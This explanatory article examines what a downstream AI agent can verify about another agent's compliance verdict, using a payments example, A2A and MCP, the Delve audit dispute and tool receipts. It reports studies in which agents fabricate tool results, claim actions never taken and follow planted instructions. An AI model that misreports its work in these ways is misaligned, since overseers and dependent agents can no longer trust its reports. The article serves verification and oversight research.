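# Relying on another AI agent's compliance check: what a downstream agent can verify

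## What a compliance check handed between AI agents consists of

A compliance assessment checks stated records against stated rules and ends in a verdict, such as whether a set of invoices follows the purchasing policy. Accountants and bank staff have long done this work by hand or with conventional software. A company can now give it to an AI agent, and a second AI agent can act on the verdict, for instance by paying the invoices, without any person reading what passes between them. The upstream agent carries out the check and reports on it, and the downstream agent receives the report and acts on it. If the downstream agent acts without repeating the check in full, it relies on the upstream agent's work. How much of that work it can verify first, and with how much effort, depends on what went into the check and how much of that the downstream agent receives.

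### Agents, tool calls and pipelines

A large language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a database or send a payment by itself. An AI agent is a program that gives such a model tools and lets it use them in steps towards a goal. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), which proposes a new message format between agents, defines an agent more broadly as "any program that calls tools and sends messages".

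A tool call is a short request in a fixed form that gives the name of a tool, such as a ledger search, and its arguments, such as two dates. The model only writes the request. The harness, which is the software around the model, runs the tool and decides what text reaches the model. Many harnesses use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that began at the AI company Anthropic. Under its current specification of tool calls, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the model selects a tool, a client program sends the call to a server, the server returns a result to the client, and the client passes the result to the model. The model therefore sees only text about the ledger, after at least two other programs have handled it.

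In a multi-agent pipeline, the output of one agent becomes the input of the next. Developers split work this way for several reasons, and the most obvious is probably that different businesses own different agents. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, describe a restaurant's agent that orders ingredients from suppliers' agents. Each supplier's agent may use private data and internal tools that the restaurant should not see. Splitting the work also lets developers limit permissions, since an agent that reads the ledger doesn't also need permission to move money.

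Better accuracy is a weaker reason. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six multi-agent designs with a single agent on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks, running everything three times. The single agent averaged 76.65% correct. One multi-agent design scored higher, at 79.70%, and the other five scored between 67.89% and 74.94%. All of them ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 that is far behind current ones. The designs mostly had agents collaborate on one question, so the result applies only loosely to a pipeline that separates checking from paying.

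### The payments example

In a hypothetical example, a company made 2,400 payments to suppliers last quarter. An upstream agent must report whether any payment broke any of ten rules. It has three sources: the payments ledger, a sanctions list (people and firms the law forbids the company to pay) and a register of approved suppliers. A downstream agent is waiting for the answer before it releases funds.

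The ledger returns only the first 500 payments. The register times out, so the upstream agent never tests the two rules that depend on it. The copy of the sanctions list is 12 days old. Despite these problems, the upstream agent returns "PASS" because it finds no violation in the data it has.

If every rule applies to every payment, a full check requires 24,000 separate judgements. The upstream agent had the data for 500 payments and eight rules, which makes 4,000 judgements, or one in six of the total. Some of those relied on the old sanctions list.

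### From the rules to the verdict

The check starts with a request, perhaps a single sentence such as "Check last quarter's supplier payments against the payment policy." The upstream agent has to turn this into a definite scope, here the text of ten rules, a start date and an end date, a set of payments and a choice of sources. This scope may be the fullest statement anyone ever has of what the check should cover. Often it exists only in the model's working text, and the next stage receives only parts of it as query arguments, such as two dates for the ledger and some supplier names for the register. The ledger holds 2,400 payments, but at this stage the upstream agent doesn't know that number, and it won't learn it unless it requests a count or the server includes one in its response.

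Each query then goes out as a tool call. The ledger's server runs the search and matches 2,400 rows. The server now has the exact query, the time and the number of matches, but it returns only what its programmer chose to put in the result.

The result reaches the harness with some standard fields around the data, and two of these are easy to misread. `isError` is false because the search ran without a fault. `resultType` is "complete". Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the alternative is "input_required", for a call that needs further input, such as a username, so "complete" describes the state of the call and not the number of records. A server can return 500 of 2,400 rows, for example because of a page limit, and still correctly label the result "complete".

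A failure of the register is handled differently. MCP separates errors in running a tool, such as a failing API, from protocol errors, such as a malformed request or a server error. Clients *should* pass tool errors to the model and *may* pass protocol errors. If the client stops waiting, it has no result from the server, and the model sees whatever the harness's programmer provided for that case. An error message would do little harm, but a model could mistake an empty list for a search that ran and found nothing.

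The sanctions list arrives complete and without error, but this does not show how old it is. MCP lets a server attach a modification time to the content it returns, but does not require one.

The model, or a script it writes, then compares the payments with the rules. A careful design records a finding for each pair, such as "payment 212, rule 4, no violation." If the model instead reads 500 rows in one pass and writes a sentence about them, it produces no separate findings for anyone to recover later. The best record the payments check could have produced at this stage is 4,000 findings, a note that two rules went untested, and the date of the sanctions list.

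That record shows only that the upstream agent found no violation when it applied eight rules to the first 500 payments, using a 12-day-old sanctions list. The original yes-or-no question was broader. When the agent reports only "PASS", a payment it never received gets the same answer as a payment it tested and found clean.

Fu and colleagues measured a related kind of loss in ChatEval, one of their six designs, in which agents with assigned roles discuss an answer. They compared the first agent's answer with the final output for 371 mathematics problems from one run. The answer changed from correct to wrong in 36 cases and from wrong to correct in 6. In one of their examples, individual agents' responses still contained the correct answer, but the final output did not. This shows that correct information at one stage of a pipeline can be missing from the next, although a discussion is not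 a summary and Fu and colleagues do not establish what caused the changes.

### The message that arrives

The last stage is the handover. Suppose the two agents use Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for communication between agents that Google launched in April 2025. The complete delivery could look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "task-118",
  "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
  "artifacts": [
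    { "artifactId": "result-1", "parts": [ { "text": "PASS" } ] }
  ]
}
```

This exchange conforms to the A2A standard, which requires a task to have an identifier and a status, and an artifact (A2A's term for an output) to have an identifier and at least one part. The fields for a description, metadata and message history are all optional, and the upstream agent determines which messages the history keeps. The state `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` means that the task finished successfully, which here means only that the upstream agent gave an answer.

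The downstream agent thus receives one word of content, with no mention of the 2,400 payments, the 500 that arrived, the two untested rules or the 12 days. A bare pass is a positive verdict like this one, given without its scope, sources, record counts or evidence. Ghosh points out that a false claim that one agent accepts becomes a premise for every agent after it. If the downstream agent releases the funds and reports that it paid only compliant suppliers, a later bookkeeping agent has even less chance of noticing the problem.

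### Sender, check and conclusion

A downstream agent can ask who sent this message, whether the check it reports took place, and whether its conclusion is right. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

In the payments example, the sender is genuine. The check took place only in part, because the upstream agent queried the ledger but did not test two of the rules. It therefore helps to break "the check took place" into smaller claims, each of which can be true or false on its own. Nobody knows whether the conclusion is true. The 1,900 payments that the upstream agent never saw may all be in order, in which case "PASS" is true by luck. An agent can also carry out a real check, reading every record, and still report the wrong verdict because it misunderstood a rule.

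Established security methods, such as encrypted connections and digital signatures, are fairly good at showing who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. Ghosh objects that the sender is the party whose reliability is in doubt. In Ghosh's example, one agent asks another to refund $120 and adds that a named person approved refunds for the order, that the refund tests passed and that it fetched the order from a given address. Authentication shows which agent made these statements, but not whether they are true. If the agent hallucinated that a failed tool call had succeeded, it will sign the false report with the same valid key.

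### What A2A and MCP standardise

MCP connects an agent to its sources. It specifies how a server describes its tools, how a client calls them and what form a result takes. A2A connects one agent to another. It specifies how an agent advertises what it can do, how a client gives it a task, which states the task passes through and how the output comes back. In the payments example, the upstream agent would query the ledger through MCP and deliver "PASS" through A2A.

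Both specifications are recent. A2A 1.0, which the Agentic AI Foundation calls the first stable version, came out in March 2026, and MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) still list 1.0.0 as the supported version for the connector's 2 November release. The current MCP specification dates from 28 July 2026. The Model Context Protocol roadmap (2026), which the maintainers updated in November, gives 30 March 2027 as the next release date.

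A2A does help a downstream agent check the sender's identity. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file with its name, skills, address and security requirements, and since version 1.0 the specification has set out exactly how to sign the card and check the signature. The foundation describes signed cards as a means of verifying identity. But Ghumare (2026) writes in *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide on the foundation's own site, that a valid signature shows that the card is intact, and the client must still decide whether it trusts the organisation behind the key. Ghumare's reading is safer for a downstream agent. In either case, the signature covers the agent's description of itself, and an artifact such as "PASS" has no signature field of its own.

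By design, A2A gives the downstream agent no evidence that the check took place. One of its guiding principles is opaque execution, which means that agents work together without sharing their plans or how their tools work. Jones and Blount defend this by arguing that the client only needs a stable contract for assigning work and following the result. That seems right when a restaurant orders tomatoes, since it will see whether they arrive. A compliance check has no such delivery to inspect, and the downstream agent would want to see the work that opaque execution hides. The core protocol doesn't require agents to report scope and record counts, but two companies could agree on an A2A extension that does, because the standard allows extensions to add structured data and further requirements.

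MCP does carry the ledger's response, but it goes to the upstream agent's client, and the downstream agent is not on that connection. The July release also removed sessions. According to the release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), each request now travels on its own and can reach any copy of the server. The protocol itself therefore does not mark the queries to the ledger, the sanctions list and the register as parts of one check. Ghumare notes that developers monitor each layer of the chain separately, so anyone who wants to trace a verdict back to a particular ledger query has to build that link.

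Ghosh concludes that neither standard lets a receiver verify claims about the sender's actions independently of the sender. In Ghosh's benchmark of 926 messages between agents, 712 were false, and a receiver using plain A2A accepted all 712. This result was nearly guaranteed, because plain A2A has no step at which a receiver could reject a false but well-formed statement. Ghosh proposes attaching signed log records to each claim. Checking whether "PASS" is the right conclusion is even further outside the scope of both protocols, which carry rules and findings as ordinary content and have no way to judge the findings against the rules.

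## Why a bare "pass" is not enough

A2A doesn't limit how much the upstream agent can send, so the agent did not have to reduce the payments check to one word. Even if the agent is honest and nobody tampers with its message, the downstream agent learns very little from "PASS".

### One message from two different checks

Suppose the payments check is run again and everything works. The ledger returns all 2,400 payments, the register responds, and the sanctions list is from that morning. The upstream agent tests all 24,000 pairs of payment and rule, finds no violation and sends "PASS". In the original run, it tested 4,000 pairs, some against an old list, and also sent "PASS". A more capable downstream model would not help, because the two messages are identical.

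Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, give the general condition. They study evaluations of AI agents, where one party reports a result and another wants to know whether the stored records support it, but their definition fits a compliance check just as well. Let $r$ and $r'$ stand for complete runs, including everything that nobody recorded. Let $c(r)$ be the true value of some claim about run $r$, and let $e(r)$ be the evidence that the system keeps from it. In this notation, the evidence suffices for the claim if no pair of runs has

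$$e(r) = e(r') \quad \text{but} \quad c(r) \neq c(r')$$

Evidence is sufficient if, whenever two runs leave the same evidence, the claim is true for both or false for both. A single pair of runs that violates this condition shows that the evidence is insufficient. Suppose the system keeps only the verdict, and the claim is "the upstream agent tested all ten rules on all 2,400 payments." The partial run and the full run both leave "PASS", but the claim is false for the partial run and true for the full run.

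Whether evidence is sufficient depends on the claim it is meant to support. "PASS" is enough to show that the upstream agent reported no violation, but that claim is of little use. A record of 4,000 findings with a note about the two untested rules would be enough to show which rules the agent tested, but not whether payment 1,300 complied. Sufficiency also doesn't depend on how careful the receiver is. As Zhu and Chang point out, a verifier that always abstains never makes a mistake, but abstaining doesn't make its evidence sufficient.

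They apply the definition to 12 claims about simulated hotel sales between AI buyers and sellers. None of the 12 can be settled from final outcomes alone, from outcomes plus a full transcript, or from a generic signed receipt. A transaction receipt with its private details opened settles six, and their own format settles all 12. They designed that format around these claims, so its score is true by construction, and the zeros follow from their own list of what each claim depends on. This makes the exercise more a worked demonstration than a measurement. Still, the zero for transcripts is a useful warning that a longer message can also lack the needed fields.

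The definition is also very strict. The downstream agent cares most about whether any payment broke a rule. Even the "PASS" from the full check is insufficient evidence that none did, because an agent that overlooks one violation sends the same message as an agent that has checked a clean quarter. If only sufficient evidence in this sense counted, no agent could ever rely on another agent's verdict. So it also makes sense to ask how far a pass should lower the estimated chance of a violation.

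### How much a pass lowers the chance of a violation

Suppose before the check there is a 10% chance that one payment broke one rule, and a 90% chance that none did. The violation is equally likely to involve any payment and any rule. If the upstream agent checks that payment against that rule, it detects the violation 95% of the time, and it never raises a false alarm. These numbers are invented, but they let us compare the two runs.

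In the partial run, the agent catches the violation only if the payment is among the 500 it received, the rule is among the eight it tested, and it then notices the problem:

$$d = \frac{500}{2400} \times \frac{8}{10} \times 0.95 \approx 15.8\%$$

So if there is a violation, the agent still returns "PASS" 84.2% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a violation exists after a pass:

$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{PASS}) = \frac{0.10\,(1-d)}{0.90 + 0.10\,(1-d)}$$

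For the partial run this is 0.0842 / 0.9842, or about 8.6%. For the full run, where $d$ is 95%, it is 0.005 / 0.905, or about 0.55%. The same word therefore leaves a risk in one case that is more than 15 times as high as in the other. Two intermediate cases show where the loss comes from:

| What the upstream agent tested | Chance of catching the violation | Chance of a violation after "PASS" |
|---|---|---|
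| Nothing | 0% | 10% |
| 500 payments, eight rules (the example) | 15.8% | 8.6% |
| 500 payments, all ten rules | 19.8% | 8.2% |
| All 2,400 payments, eight rules | 76% | 2.6% |
| All 2,400 payments, all ten rules | 95% | 0.55% |

Repairing the register would barely have helped. Most of the damage comes from the 1,900 missing payments.

The downstream agent can't tell which row applies. If it knows from experience that nine in ten of the upstream agent's checks are full and the rest are like the partial check in the example, a pass leaves a 1.4% chance of a violation. That is about two and a half times the figure for a full check, and about two thirds of the risk comes from the partial checks. If half of the checks are partial, the chance is 4.7%. But the agent can't learn these proportions from the messages, however many it collects, because they all read "PASS".

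The result depends heavily on the assumption of a single violation. If ten violations were scattered independently through the quarter, the partial check would have about an 82% chance of catching at least one. So even when the check was thin, a bare pass is decent evidence against a widespread problem, but it is poor evidence against an isolated one, such as one payment to a sanctioned firm. Other assumptions probably make the partial check look more reliable than it is. The first 500 payments aren't a random sample, and if the ledger is sorted by date, they would not include any supplier first paid in the last month. The calculation also treats the 12-day-old sanctions list as if it were new.

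### Results between "pass" and "fail"

People who automate other kinds of checks had this problem long before AI agents did, and they added more result values. XCCDF, a format for security checklists, has nine, including `error`, `unknown`, `notchecked` and `notapplicable` as well as pass and fail. SARIF, a format for the output of programs that search source code for faults, uses an empty list of results when a scan found nothing and no list when no scan was run.

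*EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026), a more recent scheme for evaluations of AI agents, gives every claim one of seven states. Only `APPLICABLE_PASS` and `APPLICABLE_FAIL` count towards a score. `NOT_APPLICABLE` means that the tested behaviour was not at issue, and `UNRESOLVED` means that the evaluation reached no answer. The other three, `EVIDENCE_INVALID`, `EVIDENCE_INCOMPLETE` and `EVALUATOR_ERROR`, record a failure of the evaluation so that nobody blames the agent under test for it. One of the design rules is "Unknown is not pass".

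If we treat each pair of payment and rule as one claim, the results for the payments example would look roughly like this. The states are approximate because neither format was designed for payments.

| Pairs | Number | XCCDF value | EIO-Agents state | After reduction to pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 received payments, eight tested rules | 4,000 | `pass` | `APPLICABLE_PASS` | pass |
| 500 received payments, two rules that need the register | 1,000 | `error` | `EVALUATOR_ERROR` | pass |
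| 1,900 missing payments, all ten rules | 19,000 | `notchecked` | `EVIDENCE_INCOMPLETE` | pass |

The last column can come from a single line of code that returns "FAIL" if any result is a failure and "PASS" otherwise. This works when every pair has been tested, but here it counts 20,000 untested pairs as passes. The opposite rule, which returns "PASS" only if every applicable pair passed, avoids this error but returns "FAIL" for a company that may have done nothing wrong, just because a server timed out. A check that can return only "PASS" or "FAIL" has to make one of these errors when some pairs are untested.

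*AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) uses three values instead. The result is positive if the evidence establishes every required obligation, negative if it establishes a violation, and unknown if it establishes neither. Gao tested this on AI agents that handled permissions, refunds and document requests, and 30 of the 32 runs finished. The three-valued check gave 23 passes, 2 failures and 5 unknowns. A check that looked only at whether the agent reached the goal gave 23 passes and 7 failures on the same runs, because it counted all five unknowns as failures. In those five runs, no trusted reply to the agent's clarifying question was available, so the evidence could not establish what the agent should have done. The numbers are small, and the goal-only check measures something slightly different, but the case shows that a two-valued result can mislead in either direction.

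A bare pass is worse than a bare fail. One established violation shows that the company broke a rule, and Gao notes that missing an unrelated fact need not remove that violation. If the partial payments check had found a violation among the first 500 payments, "FAIL" would have been correct, though it would not have identified the supplier. But "PASS" is a claim about all 24,000 pairs, so one untested pair leaves it unproven.

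Percentages have the same weakness. All 4,000 pairs that the upstream agent tested passed, so it could truthfully report a compliance rate of 100%. Gao reports such a rate together with the share of cases that the check decided, here 16.7%, and a range for the true share of passes. With $n_+$ established passes, $n_?$ unresolved cases and $N$ cases in total, the true share lies between $n_+/N$ and $(n_+ + n_?)/N$, provided that every case has a definite answer and the established passes are correct. For the payments, this range is 16.7% to 100%.

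A one-word result can omit a lot of detail. In one of Bousetouane's reference evaluations, the record for an agent that assesses credit applications contains 243 claims and ends in a single recommendation, "BLOCK". Of these claims, 93 passed, 14 failed, 87 were not applicable and 49 had invalid evidence. Of those 49, 43 rested only on a quotation that an AI juror supplied and that appeared in no source. Counting everything except failures as a pass would give a pass rate of 94% (229 of 243), while counting only the claims scored as pass or fail would give 87% (93 of 107).

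A second evaluation, of an agent that grades exams, ended with the same overall score of 49 but the recommendation "REVIEW". Both agents had followed an instruction that an attacker planted. The credit agent did so again in all five repeat tests, and the exam agent in none. Someone who received only the score could not have known which agent it described, so the score fails Zhu and Chang's definition just as "PASS" does.

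Even EIO-Agents can, under its formula, recommend PASS while a number of claims remain unresolved, unless the user adds a rule against it. Its final recommendation is PASS whenever no "decisive condition" applies, and its scores leave out unresolved claims. The record lists the obligations that the evaluation did not meet, each with a cause, but a receiver has to look at that list.

### The dispute over Delve's audit reports

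Human buyers also rely on compliance verdicts that they don't check, and in 2026 a dispute broke out over how much work had gone into some of them. Business customers often ask a software company for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the company's security controls. A Type II report covers how those controls worked over a period of time. Delve, a start-up, promised to use AI to get companies through such audits quickly. Investors had valued Delve at $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an article in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper.

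In March 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous former client of the company Delve, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company had written auditors' conclusions before any auditor saw evidence. The allegation was based on a leaked spreadsheet with links to client reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the files, 493 of which contained the same sentence about endpoint security, word for word. Some drafts already contained the auditor's verdict and test results, although the client had not yet supplied a signature, a company description or a network diagram. All 259 Type II reports had the same conclusion about security incidents, with the same word missing.

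A control on changes to key staff raises a problem similar to that of the two untested rules. For this control, all 259 reports contained "No exceptions noted", followed by an explanation that the auditor could not test it because no such changes had occurred. DeepDelver concedes that auditors typically use this wording when the triggering event never happens, and objects only that it is implausible that no client had such a change. Whether or not anyone committed fraud, a buyer who reads only "No exceptions noted" will think the control was tested and passed.

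Many buyers apparently didn't get even that far. Delve hosted "trust pages" where clients could show customers their security measures. DeepDelver writes that their own company's page was full before the company had done any compliance work, and that it listed a penetration test and data recovery exercises that never took place. DeepDelver also says that some large customers ticked a box without looking at the page or the report, while others asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment. The company couldn't answer those requests honestly, and it lost several deals. This is one anonymous client's account, but in it the buyers who discovered the problem were those who asked for the underlying evidence.

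Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to misleading claims* states that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, that customers can bring their own auditor, and that standard templates are normal in the industry. In a later statement, Delve called the posts a mix of fabricated claims, "cherry-picked screenshots" and data taken out of context. The Tech reports that on 3 April the founders spoke of a "coordinated smear campaign".

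Neither side really disputes the shared text. DeepDelver reproduces an email in which Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, attributes the leak to human error and confirms that the document contained links to draft audit reports, and Delve defends its use of templates. It is still unclear whether auditors did independent work between the drafts and the final reports. Repeated text is consistent with both accounts. Conclusions written before the client's own description fit DeepDelver's account better, although these were drafts rather than issued reports. The finished reports alone probably cannot settle the question, because a real audit that starts from a template could produce the same document as an auditor who approves the template without checking anything. The auditors' working papers would be much better evidence, since they should contain the tests themselves.

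TechInformed reports that on 24 March Delve offered its customers free re-audits and penetration tests, and that LiteLLM, a software company whose earlier certification Delve had handled, was looking for new auditors. LiteLLM had just suffered a malware attack, which TechInformed treats as separate from the dispute. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Several clients, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced that they were moving to competitors, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Observatorio Global UDLAP, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting, adds that Delve dropped substandard audit firms from its network and that Kaushik publicly admitted the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. His admission concerns quality and does not cover the alleged fabrication of conclusions. Analytics Drift reported that no regulator had taken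 formal action as of 4 April. Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026), a May article about another compliance start-up, still refers to the matter in passing as allegations.

A genuine SOC 2 report also has limits that buyers tend to forget. Jeff Brown, a faculty member at a security research firm, points out in IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that a Type II report covers specific controls during a limited period and was never a guarantee of security. A buyer who reduces it to "they have SOC 2" leaves out the scope and the dates.

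### The case for a short answer

There are sensible reasons to send only "pass". The downstream agent delegated the check to save itself work, and having to study a full report would undo part of that saving. Evidence takes time to produce and space to store, and it can expose supplier names, prices and bank details to a party that doesn't need them. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text, so thousands of findings would leave less room for the task at hand.

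The argument that receipts take too much storage and computing time seems weak on the evidence so far. Zhu and Chang measured their receipts at 9.9 KB per transaction and 0.021% of the models' running time. One such receipt for each of the 2,400 payments would total about 24 MB. At their median speed for a check with access to the private data, software could verify them all in under two seconds. These figures come from a single simulated hotel and may not carry over to a payments ledger, but even a hundredfold increase would be tolerable.

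Limited context is a better argument, but only against giving the model everything. The public parts of those receipts alone would be around 6 MB, or very roughly 1.6 million tokens. Ordinary software can check them outside the model and pass on a short result. EIO-Agents includes a one-line explanation of a score, about twenty words long, showing that 2 of 16 applicable claims failed and that the score excludes 8 more because the evaluator was at fault.

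Keeping data confidential limits what a receiver can verify. Zhu and Chang split each receipt into a public part and an encrypted part that only an auditor can open. From the public part, a receiver could still confirm that every planned transaction had left a record and that the compared groups followed the same protocol. But all eight claims about money and how the agents had been treated were inconclusive until the auditor opened the encrypted part. Publishing hashes (short fingerprints of the data) in place of the private values is not safe, because there are only so many plausible prices and a curious receiver could hash each one until it finds a match. Zhu and Chang therefore mix a fresh secret number into every fingerprint. For a payments check, this suggests that the upstream agent can share counts and dates fairly freely, but the downstream agent will have to trust someone else about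 individual payments.

A structured summary meets most of these concerns. For the payments check it could look like this:

```json
{
  "verdict": "INCONCLUSIVE",
  "violations_found": 0,
  "payments": { "received": 500, "matching_query": null },
  "rules": { "tested": 8, "not_tested": [3, 7],
             "reason": "supplier register timed out" },
  "sanctions_list_age_days": 12
}
```

The value `null` means the ledger's server never reported how many payments matched the query. The message contains no supplier names or amounts and takes up perhaps a hundred tokens. If the downstream agent knows from elsewhere that there were 2,400 payments, it can calculate the 8.6% itself. Otherwise, it at least learns that the total is missing. A few lines of code can then hold back the funds whenever a count is `null` or a rule is on the untested list, so this safeguard doesn't depend on a model or a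 busy buyer reading to the end.

This works only if the numbers are true, and in this design the upstream agent writes them. A language model can write `"received": 500` whether the query returned 500 payments or failed. The summary is the same in both cases, so by Zhu and Chang's definition it isn't sufficient even for the claim that the upstream agent read the ledger.

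## Whether the named data sources were actually accessed

Language models sometimes report tool results they never received, so a false entry such as `"received": 500` can appear without an attacker or a dishonest company. Studies published in 2026 give some idea of when this happens.

### How often agents misreport tool use

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,024 items in which the tool always fails. Each item asks for one exact value from a fictional company system, such as an account balance or a product's stock level. The harness forces the model to call the tool, which returns something unusable no matter how often the model retries. The only honest response is to report that the retrieval failed.

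A second model compared each response with the tool's output and counted two kinds as dishonest. Some responses stated a value that the output could not support. Others withheld the value but invented a reason, such as a policy against showing balances. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from mid-2025 that is far behind current ones, with a prompt that told it to base its answer on the value from the tool. Of its responses, 14.10% were dishonest, counting only the 688 items that asked for something within the tool's stated purpose. The rate depended mostly on whether the tool reported an error:

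| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Error: server fault | 0.0% |
| Error: timeout | 0.0% |
| "ok", with the value redacted | 45.3% |
| "ok", with unreadable characters in place of the value | 23.3% |
| "ok", with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "ok", without the field that held the answer | 14.0% |
| "ok", with an empty result | 8.1% |
| "ok", cut off before the value | 3.5% |

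The benchmark uses all eight failure types equally often, so the 14.10% is an average that includes two types with no dishonest responses. The average over the six failure types labelled "ok" is 18.8%. In the payments example, the register's timeout belongs in the second row if the harness passes an error message to the model. If the harness instead returns an empty list with the status "ok", the timeout belongs in a row with 8.1%.

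The best remedy that Sethi and colleagues tried was a short addition to the prompt that required the model to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer. This reduced the dishonest share of responses to 0.87% (6 of 688). Two other instructions told the model to verify the output but gave it no such status to report, and they reduced the share only to 4.51% and 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. They also found that the standard prompts of nine popular frameworks for building agents contain no instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

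There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the 0.87%. Every tool in the benchmark fails, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would get a perfect score, and the experiment doesn't measure how often the new line makes a model reject good data. The gain was also smaller when the line was added to the frameworks' own prompts. With the smolagents prompt, for example, the rate fell from 12.06% to 5.81%. The status line is still the model's own statement, although ordinary software can at least read it and stop a payment when it is missing.

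Agents also report results without calling a tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. An answer counted as fabricated if the agent had obtained no tool output but still stated a result that should have come from a tool. The fabrication rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. These rates are lower bounds because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that an AI judge flagged.

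Much of this came from the harness. When a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same piece of text, the harness took the final answer and ended the run without executing the call. The answer then described a result the model had predicted. This pattern accounts for 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model called no tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. Developers can therefore probably remove much of the problem without changing the model. Simulating the tools doesn't seem to be the cause, since in a pilot with four OpenAI models and 80 tasks, the fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

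Reading the answers is a poor way to find these cases. 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers passed a simple word comparison with a reference text, but only 5.6% passed a program's check of the actual tool calls and values. In a sample of 85 runs, the majority of three human annotators accepted eight plausible answers from agents that had not run any tools. The annotators could compare the answers only with a description of each task, and a downstream agent that receives only a pass has even less information.

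The same thing happens in more realistic settings. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) reports joint tests by the AI safety institutes of Korea and Singapore, in which three unnamed models did 12 office and customer-service tasks. Some agents claimed to have sent a message, uploaded a file or redacted information when the log contained no such action. In a flight booking, one agent clicked "Pay" and reported a message that the payment was complete. No page it had loaded showed this message, and the next view of the page still showed the payment form. The agent then put two flights in the user's calendar and told the user that the booking was done. The paper gives no rate for this behaviour, but the AI judge generally recognised such cases because it could compare the agent's account with the list of tool calls.

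Gurram and Sethi and colleagues name no model newer than August 2025, so their percentages are a poor guide to current rates. Newer models may well file false reports less often. But even if only one report in a thousand were false, a downstream agent couldn't tell which one from the text alone.

### Tool receipts

The harness runs the tool calls, so it can keep an accurate record of them even when the model's account is wrong. A tool receipt is such a record with a signature that the model can't produce. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system of this kind called NabaOS. In the payments example, it would work as follows:

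1. The model asks for a ledger search. The harness runs it and receives 500 payments.
2. The harness computes two hashes, one of the query and one of the raw output. It also counts the results and extracts a few facts, such as names, dates or prices.
3. It signs the receipt with a secret key, using a method called HMAC. HMAC combines the data and the key into a short code, and nobody without the key can compute the right code.
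4. The model gets the ledger's output and the receipt's number, but not the key.
5. The model writes its report. It also adds a label to each claim that gives the kind of evidence and the number of the receipt.
6. A separate program looks up each receipt, checks the signature and compares the claim with the contents.

The receipt for the ledger search could look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "r-0417",
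  "tool_name": "ledger_search",
  "input_hash": "4be0...",
  "output_hash": "91d7...",
  "result_count": 500,
  "facts": { "first_payment": "P-0001" },
  "timestamp_ms": 1791200000000,
  "duration_ms": 850,
  "signature": "e03a..."
}
```

In step 6, the program's check depends on the claim's label. For a direct report of tool output, such as "the ledger returned 500 payments", it compares the number with `result_count`, so it would catch the error if the model wrote 2,400. For an inference, such as "these payments look routine", it only confirms that the underlying data exists. For "no supplier is on the sanctions list", it confirms that the search returned nothing. For a claim about an outside source, it looks for a call that fetched that source. It flags a claim with no evidence as unverifiable. The upstream agent has to state separate claims for these checks to work, because a bare pass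 contains nothing to match with a receipt.

The check for absence has the same weakness seen in the benchmark of failing tools. Suppose a sanctions search fails and the harness returns an empty list instead of an error. The receipt then correctly records zero results, and the program confirms that no supplier is on the sanctions list.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 simulated scenarios in four languages. Of these, 600 were clean, and the other 1,200 each had one of six kinds of error inserted into an otherwise correct response:

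| Inserted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never took place | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The system raised a false alarm in 4% of clean scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six types average 87%. Since each type had 200 cases, the overall rate should equal that average. A lookup should also catch every receipt number that doesn't exist, yet 5.8% of invented calls got through, presumably because the program sometimes fails to work out which call a sentence refers to. Basu acknowledges that errors models make on their own may be subtler than inserted ones.

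According to Basu's text, changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula covers only the receipt's number, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Someone with the raw output can still check the count by hashing the output, comparing the hash with `output_hash` and recounting the payments. A downstream agent that receives only the receipt can't do this, so a company that adopts the design should make sure the signature also covers the count.

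HMAC uses the same secret key to create and check a signature. A downstream agent at another company would therefore need a copy of the key to check receipts, and could then forge them. NabaOS avoids this problem because one harness both writes and checks the receipts before a user sees the response. Between companies, a public-key signature is better because the signer keeps one key private and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

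### Records that the agent cannot write

Ghosh proposes a message format called Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), which uses public-key signatures. A separate service, the signer, holds the keys and keeps a log that the agent cannot write to. The agent submits each tool call to the signer, which decides whether to allow it and logs the decision.

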